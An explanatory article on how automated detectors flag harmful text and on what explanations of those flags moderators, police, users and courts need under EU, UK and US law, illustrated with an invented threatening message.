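# Explaining Automated Flags of Harmful Text to Moderators and Police

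## What a flag is and what it means to explain one

Automated flagging uses software to pick out posts, comments and private messages that may contain hate speech, threats, extremist material or grooming (an adult winning a child's trust to abuse the child). The software, called a detector, is a model that takes a text and returns a harm label or a score between 0 and 1. A platform or police force sets a threshold, and any output above it is a flag, which a person or another program then acts on. That person, the reviewer, is either a moderator working for the platform or a police investigator. Explaining a flag means telling the reviewer, or someone the decision later affects, why the text scored as high as it did.

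Platforms have filtered spam and blocked keywords for many years. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the digital-rights group EFF, York and McSherry (2026) trace the wider use of AI from 2017, when Facebook described using it against violent extremist posts, through 2020, when the pandemic suddenly left platforms with fewer human moderators. They now regard it as permanent. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* collects the reasons that online platforms must file for their moderation decisions in the EU. In early September 2026 it held 3.8 billion filings from the previous 180 days, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. Those counts include images and product listings, so they are a poor measure of text moderation alone. TikTok's EU figures for the second half of 2025 covered about 112 million removed items, including comments for the first time.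 Automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, according to the trade publication Global Dating Insights. Worldwide, TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026 and reinstated 8.8 million after further review, according to allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 800,000 Videos in Kenya for Platform Violations* (2026).

### From a message to a decision

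In an invented example, a teenager writes in a group chat, "Tell Marcus I'll be outside the gym on Friday. He knows what he did." The message could be a threat, or a joke about a pizza Marcus didn't pay for. A detector gives it a score of 0.91 for violent threat. Because the score is above the platform's threshold of 0.80, the message becomes a flag.

Three kinds of detector are in use, and each computes a score such as 0.91 differently. A small encoder classifier converts the text into a list of numbers $h$ and computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are weights learned from examples that people have labelled and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A general-purpose language model gets the platform's policy and the message in a prompt and assigns probabilities to the possible next words. The score can be the probability of "harmful" divided by the combined probability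 of "harmful" and "harmless". A reasoning guard is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before giving a harm verdict, so the probability of the verdict depends on that reasoning as well as on the message.

The encoder is the traditional choice. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) found that researchers had mostly treated abuse detection as learning from labelled examples. In April 2025, *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) still described moderation by large language models as largely experimental. It expected platforms to combine the two approaches, with models that are cheaper to run handling the easy cases and passing the hard ones to large language models. A year later, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* listed both classifiers and reasoning models among the company's detection tools.

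An encoder returns only a number, so any reasons have to come from a separate procedure run afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. Wisniak points out that most moderation classifiers learn from labels that people assigned under a policy, never from the policy's text. If the flag on the Marcus message cites rule 4.2 but an encoder produced the score, the citation doesn't describe anything inside the encoder. A language model is at least given the text of the rule, though the rule may not have affected its verdict.

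Some harms develop over many messages. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, built its Sentinel system because grooming becomes apparent over a long period, while ordinary filters check a line or a few lines. Sentinel takes one-minute snapshots of chat and compares them with two indexes, one of benign messages and one of chats that Roblox had found to involve child endangerment, according to FIPA's *Roblox rolls out open source AI system to protect kids from predators*. Highlighting a single phrase would explain very little about such a flag.

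Once a text is over the threshold, the platform may remove it without human review. If a person does review it, the process resembles the one described in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). There, trained staff read the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time because, the company says, automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Staff can dismiss the flag, ban the account and the user's other accounts, or send the case for a deeper investigation that rates the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. The Marcus message could therefore lead to no action, removal, a ban, or a police visit.

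The gap between the second-last step and the last one can be wide. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account for possible furthering of violence, and the company banned it without telling the police. The following February, police allege, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" at the time, but would refer the same account today under its revised criteria. Those criteria allow for users who never mention a target, a means or a date. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert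 the police, which the company denies. In either version, the detector flagged the user. The dispute is over how people interpreted the flag, and explaining the detector's score would not have settled what the user was planning.

### Why an accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose a platform carries 10 million messages a day and 100 of them are truly harmful. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. That gives 90 true flags. It also gives about 10,000 false ones, because 0.1% of 9,999,900 harmless messages is a lot of messages. With $\pi$ for the share of messages that are harmful, $r$ for the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ for the false-flag rate, the chance that a given flag is right is

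$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.00001}{0.9 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.009.$$

Fewer than 1 flag in 100 is right. The same detector's accuracy, the share of all messages it sorts correctly, is 99.9%. A detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.999%. To make half the flags right while still catching 90 messages, the detector's makers would have to cut the false-flag rate about 110-fold, to nine in a million. Raising the threshold lowers the false-flag rate, but the detector then usually misses some of the 90.

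Real base rates can be lower still. Roblox (2025) said its users sent 6.1 billion chat messages a day and that Sentinel helped produce about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation in half a year. That is roughly one report for every 900 million messages. This ratio is only a loose guide to how rare exploitation is, since a report can rest on many messages and some exploitation surely goes unreported.

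At a minute each, the day's 10,090 flags would take a reviewer 168 hours to read. A reviewer who dismissed them all unread would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss all 90 people in danger. Knowing the detector's accuracy doesn't help the reviewer choose between flags, because the figure is the same for every one. The score helps somewhat if higher scores are more often right, but a bare 0.91 gives the reviewer nothing to check against the message. The reviewer needs information that tends to differ between the 90 true flags and the 10,000 false ones, such as the words that drove the score or a reason that can be checked against the conversation and rejected if it doesn't fit. An explanation that looks equally good on true and false flags is about as little help as the accuracy figure.

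### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

The Marcus message can illustrate the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. Imagine that an engineer deletes the word "Friday" and the score falls from 0.91 to 0.20, whereas deleting the whole second sentence leaves it at 0.90. Perhaps many of the threats in the training data came from a single incident that involved a Friday. A reviewer might receive the explanation "names a target and implies revenge". That is plausible, because it is how a person would argue for the flag, but it is unfaithful, because it has almost nothing to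 do with the score. If the reviewer instead received the message with only "Friday" highlighted, the explanation would be faithful, but most reviewers would take it for a bug. It would still be the better guide to how much weight the flag deserves, because it shows that the score depends on an accident of the training data.

Plausible explanations are easy to produce. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a set-up in which an extra component, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a text to go with the model's output, but nothing ties that text to what the model did. A platform that had a language model write explanations for an older encoder's flags would have much the same problem. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They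 argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also from 2020, goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue in itself.

Asking reviewers whether an explanation seems right therefore doesn't test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if reviewers could tell, they would already understand the model and need no explanation. Better decisions by reviewers don't establish faithfulness either. In the paper's thought experiment, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when it highlights words, and their decisions improve, although the highlights don't show how the model reached its output. A moderation manager might well accept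 such highlights for the better decisions, but a defence lawyer shouldn't, because they don't explain why the model flagged the text.

Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable. An explanation that people can read leaves out most of the computation, so it will be wrong about some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose judging faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks and models or for regions of the input. For example, highlighted words might be faithful enough to explain flags on short threats in English but not on month-long conversations. Measuring the degree is hard because nobody can observe the true process directly, and each test is a proxy with its own assumptions. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes this as an open problem and notes that conclusions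 can vary across tasks and models.

### Evidence about the detector and evidence about the user

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the detector. It can show that "Friday" drove the score, but not whether Marcus is in danger. To judge that, the reviewer needs evidence about the sender, such as the earlier messages, whether the two boys are friends, and whether anyone has complained before. The two kinds of evidence can conflict. A detector may rely on a poor cue and still, by luck, flag a real threat. Conversely, "names a target and implies revenge" may be a sound argument about the message but a false description of how the detector scored it. A reviewer can still use that argument, provided nobody presents it as the reason for the score.

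Researchers also distinguish local explanations, which cover one decision, from global explanations, which cover the whole model. "Friday" is a local explanation. A global one would describe how the detector treats days and places across all messages, or which groups of users it flags too often. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) distinguishes justifying a particular decision from teaching people how a system behaves in general, and criticises the literature for largely ignoring the teaching. It also distinguishes between explanations that come from the decision process itself and rationalisations made afterwards, and warns that the recipient may be unable to tell them apart.

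### Four audiences

A platform reviewer has perhaps a minute and wants to know whether this flag is one of the 90 and where in the text to look. A local explanation serves that purpose if it is short and its quality varies with the quality of the flag.

An investigator comes to the case later and asks what justifies further inquiry and what the police can verify for themselves. Much of the information that helps answer these questions is not about the detector. Roblox (2026) told US senator Chuck Grassley that its safety staff could now tag cases by type of harm, such as sadistic online exploitation. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives such reports in the United States, had said that clear identification would help. In a later letter, Roblox reported that it had added a note to its text-chat reports to help the police sort them, and had changed its reporting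 threshold to cut down on reports that nobody could act on.

The affected user wants to know what they did wrong and how to contest the decision. Kiritchenko and colleagues recount that in 2020 Facebook's software was removing small businesses' seemingly harmless advertisements, and the owners couldn't prevent further removals because they couldn't work out the reason. EU law now requires platforms to give users reasons, and contesting a decision often works. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users presumably appeal the decisions they think are wrong, so 30% is not the error rate of moderation as a whole.

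A court or an auditor asks whether the decision rested on permissible grounds, and whether the system's decisions generally do. Sheh and Monteath hold that forensic and compliance work requires the true reason for a decision, whereas a plausible explanation may be enough, or even better, for everyday users of something like a service robot. Moderation doesn't divide this neatly, because a banned user who appeals is an everyday user with a compliance dispute, and a plausible but false story about the ban would lead them to contest the wrong thing. An auditor also has to look beyond a single message. After learning that "Friday" pushed the Marcus message over the threshold, they would want to know how many other people the platform had flagged for naming a day of the week.

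## What the law asks for at each decision point

The flag on the Marcus message can set off a chain of decisions. The platform may remove the message or ban the sender, who can complain. It may also tell the police, who may then want a warrant and, much later, a conviction. Legislators and courts have attached separate duties to these steps, and nearly all of those duties concern the decision that follows a flag rather than the score behind it. A detector that flags a post to moderators only has to return a number and need not give reasons. According to *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), a user in the EU who reports a post as illegal must explain why in enough detail for the platform to act, and must include the post's address and a statement of good faith.

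### Removals and bans in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to all online platforms since February 2024. Article 15 requires every provider that moderates content, apart from small companies, to publish a yearly report covering what it uses automated tools for, "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", and any safeguards. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break the accuracy indicators down by language. The Act doesn't specify which errors to count, so a platform could report 99.9% accuracy for the detector in the earlier example, even though nearly all its flags are wrong. An auditor should ask for the share of flags that turned out to be right.

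Article 17 deals with individual decisions. A platform that removes or demotes a text, or suspends an account, must send the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The statement has to cover:

- what the platform did, where it applies and for how long
- the facts and circumstances the platform relied on
- whether software detected the text or took part in the decision
- which law or platform rule the text broke, and why
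- how the user can seek redress

The statement must be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, and precise enough for the user to contest the decision effectively.

An unfaithful explanation can satisfy one of these requirements and fail another. Suppose the platform's software removed the Marcus message without human review because it contained the word "Friday". The sentence "your message names a target and implies revenge" would explain why the message broke the rule against threats, but it would misstate what the platform relied on. Read this way, Article 17 requires a faithful account of a fully automated removal, although it doesn't use the word "faithful". If a moderator read the message and removed it for the implied revenge, the same sentence would be true regardless of why the detector flagged it. The platform would only have to add that software had found the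 message. This reading is not settled law. Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised*, notes that case law on the DSA is scarce and that the EU's Court of Justice has given no clear guidance.

In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court issued one of the few rulings on Article 17, in a case about a text post. The social network X had restricted the visibility of Danny Mekić's account after its software wrongly connected his post about EU child-protection policy with child sexual exploitation. The court found that X had breached Article 17 because its general replies hadn't given him a specific reason. A platform can't meet the duty by telling a user only that an automated system found a possible violation.

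The Marcus message went to a private group chat, where the DSA offers less protection. Article 17 covers hosting services, which store what their users provide, and a chat service may count as one. The complaint rules in Article 20 cover only online platforms, which spread information to the public. Under the DSA's preamble, private messaging between a limited number of people whom the sender has chosen does not count as an online platform, but public groups and open channels may.

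Data protection law adds a stronger duty when decisions are fully automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects, and Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The court said that giving her a formula would not be enough, but that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. For the Marcus message, that would mean telling the sender that the score would have been 0.20 without "Friday". Of all the rules discussed here,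 this duty to explain comes closest to explicitly requiring faithfulness.

Whether a ban is serious enough to trigger this right depends on what the account means to its owner. In a parallel judgment, the Amsterdam court held that the restriction had affected Mekić seriously enough. A platform may still have the duty even if a person merely approves the software's output. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right where a lender "draws strongly" on it. A court could apply the same reasoning to a flag that moderators almost always follow.

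### Complaints

Under Article 20 of the DSA, users have at least six months to complain about a removal or ban. The platform must give a reasoned answer under the supervision of qualified staff and may not decide the complaint "solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are again exempt. The Act does not generally require a person to look at the text before the platform removes it. Enarsson concludes that the Act mainly requires transparency and leaves users to ask for human review. The EU's separate regulation on terrorist content does require platforms that use technical measures against such content to provide safeguards, in particular human oversight and verification.

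The human reviewer's task at this stage is to supply reasons that the software can't. *Platforms on the hook* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) describes a speech in which a Pakistani politician told parliament that public officials, himself included, should be hanged. Meta's automated systems flagged a video of it 45 times as possible incitement. Two moderators disagreed about whether it broke the rules, and specialists decided that it didn't. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions, agreed. A perfectly faithful explanation of those flags would presumably have identified the words about hanging, but the case depended on who was speaking, where, and whether anyone would take him literally.

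A complaint handler therefore has to check whether the original decision was based on the reasons the platform gave the user, and judge the text afresh. An explanation of the detector helps only with the check, and it may interfere with the fresh judgment if it persuades the handler that the matter is already settled.

### Removals and bans in the UK and the US

The duties on illegal content in the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 took effect in March 2025. The Act has no general counterpart to the EU's statement of reasons. Section 10 requires a platform's terms of service to describe any "proactive technology" it uses to meet those duties and how it works. Section 21 requires a complaints procedure for users whose posts the platform removes or whose accounts it bans. One ground of complaint is that the platform used the technology in a way its terms did not cover. Users may struggle to raise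 that complaint, because the Act doesn't generally oblige the platform to tell them that software was involved in the decision.

Section 192 matters more to the reviewer. Before treating a text as illegal, a platform needs reasonable grounds to infer that all elements of an offence are present, including the sender's state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence may succeed. It must consider all relevant information reasonably available to it, and the section expressly makes it relevant whether people, software or both made the judgement. The offence of sending a threatening communication requires a threat of death or serious harm, and the sender must have intended someone to fear that it would be carried out, or been reckless about whether they would. A score of 0.91 doesn't establish any of this. A platform can avoid deciding whether a message is illegal by removing it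 under its own rules, which may be broader than the criminal law.

The United States has no federal equivalent of either law. Florida and Texas passed laws that require large platforms to explain individual removals, and the platforms' trade associations challenged both as violations of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts without deciding whether the explanation requirements were constitutional.

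### Telling the police

Article 18 of the DSA requires a hosting service to tell the police or courts promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens a person's life or safety. The service must pass on "all relevant information available". The Article doesn't specify whether a detector's score counts as relevant, or whether the service has to explain why its software flagged the text.

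US law also focuses on the report's contents. Providers must report child abuse images and, since 2024, apparent online enticement of children to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know of them, but they don't have to search for them. Reporting most other threats is voluntary. A provider may disclose messages if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. AI companies that report their users to the police, as OpenAI now does, use their own criteria to make that judgement. None of these rules requires an accurate explanation of why the text was flagged, even though the police may act on the report within hours.

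### Detectors that the police run themselves

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that qualify. Its law-enforcement entries cover systems that police use, or that others use on their behalf, for:

- assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- polygraphs and similar tools
- evaluating the reliability of evidence
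- assessing a person's risk of offending
- profiling people in the course of detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime

A platform that runs a text detector for its own moderation falls outside these entries, so its users can't invoke the Act's right to an explanation and must rely on the DSA and the GDPR.

For a police force, the legal requirements depend on whether the detector judges texts or people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May and are not binding. AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, a page on the Commission's information site for the Act, gives examples. A system that scans online advertisements in the sex industry and flags those most likely to involve human trafficking doesn't count as evaluating evidence, because it only filters content for people to examine. A system that classifies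 users as potential extremists from their posts, posting patterns and networks is high-risk, because it profiles them.

For the Marcus message, these examples suggest that the high-risk rules would probably not cover a police tool that searches public posts for threats and queues them for officers to read. The rules would cover a tool that estimates how likely Marcus is to be attacked, how likely the sender is to attack him, or how credible Marcus's later statement to the police is. The Act would ban the tool that assesses the sender if it relied solely on profiling the sender.

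High-risk systems are hard to separate from others in practice. The Service Desk treats software that looks for suspicious patterns in financial transactions as outside the entries, but as high-risk once it adds personal data and assesses the people behind the transactions. By analogy, a text detector is more likely to count as high-risk as it takes in a sender's earlier messages and contacts, which a reviewer needs to tell a threat from a joke. A police version of Roblox's Sentinel, which follows chat over time, would probably be high-risk, although Roblox's own use of it is not. An exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks doesn't apply here because it never covers profiling.

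Articles 13 and 14 are two of the three articles that govern explanations once a system is high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that built the system, to make sure the police force can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limitations. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such ability may have little to describe. Article 14 requires a design that lets the officers who oversee the system interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and overrule it. Officers cannot interpret the output correctly if an explanation misrepresents the detector, so Article 14 implicitly requires explanations to be faithful.

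Under Article 86, someone who suffers a legal or similarly significant effect from a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the police for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The police could comply by saying that software ranked the sender's account first and that an officer then read 40 messages and applied for a warrant. They wouldn't have to say why the software ranked the account first unless the reason was one of the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can also restrict the right, for example to protect an investigation.

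Most of these duties are not yet in force. The original Act set them to apply from August 2026, but amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. The amendments didn't change Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it may not yet cover any systems because the article that defines high-risk systems is among those postponed.

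In the meantime, the main EU rule is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the data protection law for police work. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. The right to an explanation appears only in the preamble. The prohibition may well cover a detector that automatically places senders on a watch list, but it does not cover one that queues messages for officers to read.

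The Court of Justice has been stricter than the text of the Directive. *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned software that screens air passengers' booking data for possible terrorists and serious criminals. On individual review, at least five in six of the people it identified turned out to be wrong matches. The court ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria, partly because it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match, which would deprive passengers of an effective remedy. The ruling interprets the law on passenger data and does not directly bind police use of text detectors, but a defence lawyer would have good reason to cite it against any police flag that nobody can explain.

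### Language models and the police Covenant

The AI Act doesn't cover UK police forces, but in 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates them, adopted a *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing* that lists explainability among its principles. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that general-purpose language models can't meet commitments of this kind.

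Relins and Birks begin with narrow systems, such as a classifier trained for one task. Its developers can vary the inputs, see which ones change the output, and measure how often it is wrong. A general-purpose model is far larger and accepts any request, and its vendor usually keeps its inner workings secret. It also writes fluent justifications, and an officer reading a risk summary can't tell whether they are faithful or merely plausible. Relins and Birks don't think human review solves this, because to find an error in a long analysis, the officer has to work out the correct analysis independently, and then the model has saved no work. They call for a pause on operational police use until researchers have developed evaluations for specific policing tasks. The pause would cover any system that contains a general-purpose model, however narrow its task appears.

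The argument seems too sweeping for flags on short texts. A police force can use labelled messages to measure the error rate of a language model that may answer only "harmful" or "harmless". The force can also delete "Friday" and run the model again without access to its inner workings. An officer can read the Marcus message in a few seconds and doesn't need to trust the model's account of it. The argument is much stronger for a model that condenses six months of chat between an adult and a child into a page of concerns. An officer would have to read all six months of chat to check that page, and most officers won't have time.

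### From a flag to a warrant

*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) considers what the police could do if an AI system flagged someone as suspicious without an explanation. Levy and Robinson, senior technical officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ and its cyber security centre, wrote it in a personal capacity. They were discussing encrypted services, where the company can't read its users' messages. Some people had proposed that AI could look for abusers in the remaining data, such as who contacts whom and how often. Levy and Robinson give the example of a new account that contacts many apparent children and is rejected by most of them, which could be grooming but could also be spam.

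The police would then receive a tip that a named person is probably doing something wrong, from a company that in effect admits "we can't explain why and we can't give you any evidence". Surveillance and arrest are highly intrusive and require strong justification, which Levy and Robinson think such a tip almost certainly wouldn't provide. They think this leads towards the world of *Minority Report*, a film in which police arrest people for crimes they haven't yet committed.

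One could argue that a flag need only prompt someone to read the text, which then supplies the grounds. If a moderator opens a flagged conversation and finds an adult asking a 12-year-old for photographs, the request justifies the warrant, and the detector's reasons no longer matter much. Levy and Robinson describe existing practice this way, with software passing content to moderators, who make the final decision on referral. For encrypted services, they suggest running a language model on the child's device. If it detected signs of grooming, it would warn the child and encourage them to report the conversation so that a person could read it.

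Their objection is therefore decisive against tips that arrive without content, but much weaker against a flagged text that someone can read. It keeps some force for texts like the Marcus message. An officer who reads "He knows what he did" learns little about the sender's intentions. If the warrant application relies on the score of 0.91 to fill that gap, the unexplained classification is again one of the grounds for the warrant.

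### Who may read the text first

In the United States, what the law requires also depends on who opens the text. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, so the police normally need a warrant to open someone's private messages. The amendment doesn't restrict private companies acting on their own. Under the private-search rule, which the Supreme Court applied in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the police may repeat a private party's search if they don't go significantly beyond it. An officer may therefore read a message without a warrant if a moderator has already read it and sent it to the police.

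The federal appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a machine has flagged but no person at the company has opened. In all four leading cases, which concern images of child abuse, the company had compared a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each uploaded file with the hashes of known abuse images. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit held that a detective could open the matching files without a warrant because the match had already made their contents almost certain. The Sixth Circuit reached the same result in *United States v. Miller* (2020), where the defendant hadn't seriously disputed the reliability of the matching.

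The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google had reported four email attachments with only a general label for what they showed, and an agent opened them without a warrant. The court held that he had gone beyond Google's search, because he learned what the images depicted and used those details to obtain a warrant. In *United States v. Maher* (2024) the Second Circuit also held that a hash match doesn't permit the police to view a file without a warrant, but it let the prosecution use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

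These rulings apply to text only in part, and mostly against the police. A hash match means that the file is a copy or near-copy of something a person has already seen and labelled. The closest equivalent in text is a copy of a known extremist manifesto. When a detector flags a new message, it is making a prediction about words that may have been read only by the people in the chat. A flag from the detector that is right about 9 times in 1,000 provides none of the near-certainty that persuaded the courts in *Reddick* and *Miller*. Police who want to open an unread private message based on such a flag will probably need a warrant in all four circuits. Public posts are different because anyone can read them, and so are messages that another member of the chat hands over.

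The rule also limits how much the police may read. If a moderator opened only the Marcus message, an officer who reads the rest of the chat has probably begun a new search. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a company's filter had matched one of four images attached to an email. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children then opened the email and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit treated the center as part of the government and held that its search went beyond the company's. The account sent to the police therefore has to list which messages a person read, as well as which words affected the score.

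To issue the warrant, a judge has to find probable cause, which the Supreme Court describes as a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. The closest precedent for relying on a flag alone may be *Florida v. Harris* (2013), which concerned a drug-sniffing dog. A dog can't explain its alerts either, but the court held that an alert can establish probable cause if the dog has performed reliably in training or testing, and that the defendant may challenge that record. On this approach an unexplained flag can be useful in principle, which is a point against Levy and Robinson, at least in American law. But the record would have to show how often the detector's flags are right, not its overall accuracy, and a 1% hit rate is far below a fair probability.

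### At trial

The rules of evidence don't apply when a judge issues a search warrant, so disputes about machine-generated evidence mostly arise at trial. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover machine output that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The court could admit the output only if it met the standard for expert testimony, which requires that it help the jury, rest on sufficient data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The rule could take effect on 1 December 2027 at the earliest, and only if the Supreme Court adopts it and Congress doesn't block it.

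The rule would rarely affect an ordinary flag, because a prosecutor who wants to prove that the sender threatened Marcus will show the jury the message, not its score. The rule would matter if the prosecution offered the model's output as evidence, such as its conclusion that the same person wrote two anonymous threats, or that a long series of friendly messages follows the pattern of grooming. The rule doesn't mention explanations, but a party would struggle to show that a method worked reliably in a particular case without some faithful account of what the model did with that text.

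### The duties side by side

| Decision point | Rule | Required content | Is faithfulness required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using detectors at scale (EU) | DSA, Article 15 | Public report on purposes, accuracy, possible error rate and safeguards | No; the duty concerns overall performance |
| Removal or ban (EU) | DSA, Article 17 | For the user: facts relied on, use of automation, rule broken and why, redress | Implied by "relied on" |
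| Ban by software alone, with serious effects (EU) | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | For the user, on request: procedure and principles actually applied | Nearly in terms |
| Complaint (EU) | DSA, Article 20 | For the user: reasoned decision under qualified staff, not by automation alone | Implied for the decision's reasons, not for the score |
| Removal or ban (UK) | Online Safety Act, sections 10, 21 and 192 | For all users: how the technology works; a complaints route; reasonable grounds before treating a text as illegal | No |
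| Report to police (EU) | DSA, Article 18 | For the authorities: the suspicion and all relevant information | No |
| Police decision by software alone (EU) | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | For the person: at least human intervention; explanation only in the preamble | Implied at most |
| Police use of a high-risk system (EU, from December 2027) | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | For the force and its officers: accuracy, limits, means of interpreting and overruling the output | Implied by correct interpretation |
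| Police decision based on a high-risk system (EU) | AI Act, Article 86 | For the person, on request: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Implied |
| Police use of AI (UK) | Police chiefs' Covenant | A commitment to explainability, without statutory force | Implied |
| Opening a private text or obtaining a warrant (US) | Fourth Amendment | For the judge: facts showing a fair probability; without a warrant, proof that a private party had already read the text | No; reliability counts |
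| Machine output at trial (US) | Proposed Rule 707, not in force | For the court: sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied | Implied |

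## What moderators and investigators say they need

Article 14 of the AI Act will require that officers can interpret a high-risk system's output, but it does not specify what they should see on their screens. A few researchers have asked people who use such tools, or might use them, what the tools should show. Most of these studies are small.

### Investigators

*Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement* (Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues, 2024) is the closest match to a flag on text. It reports interviews with Dutch police employees who use a text classifier. The employees cared a great deal about whether an explanation was usable and useful, and less about whether it made the model interpretable or understandable. Faithfulness may still be important, since users are unlikely to ask for a quality they can't see.

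*Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on 11 interviews with 12 criminal investigators at one UK agency. The investigators came from three teams that handle the same type of crime, which the paper keeps confidential. The agency didn't allow recordings, so the remarks in the paper come from interviewers' notes and may not be the investigators' exact words. Two researchers went through the notes separately and ended up with 827 distinct requirements.

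The investigators wanted a summary report of the tool's findings, with a few key elements they could go back and check. One suggested adding a confidence score and wanted the tool to indicate when a result was uncertain. Another would rather wait longer for a more accurate answer, and defined accuracy as understanding context the way a human does. Some were still worried about speed, and in two sets of notes ease of use is listed as the most important quality, which fits the Dutch result.

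One investigator complained that an existing tool produced many false positives. The researchers' design uses several models trained to look for the same thing, so that the system doesn't miss a crime. If the system flags a text whenever any one model does, investigators will get more false positives. Specifying only "accuracy" leaves open whether to accept more false positives in order to miss fewer crimes.

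The German study is about burglary rather than text. Police in North Rhine-Westphalia use a system called SKALA to predict each week which residential areas face a higher risk of break-ins. For *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing* (2025), Beer, Mindlin and colleagues watched four analysts in three departments work with the predictions. The researchers then gave each analyst about an hour with a tool that answered set questions, such as which factors mattered most. They had no access to SKALA's real model, so the tool explained an imitation trained on SKALA's outputs. The imitation was weak. In some regions it found only a quarter of the risk areas, and in others it found half, but nearly four in five of its alarms were false. The analysts' reactions are therefore better evidence about the form of explanations than about SKALA itself.

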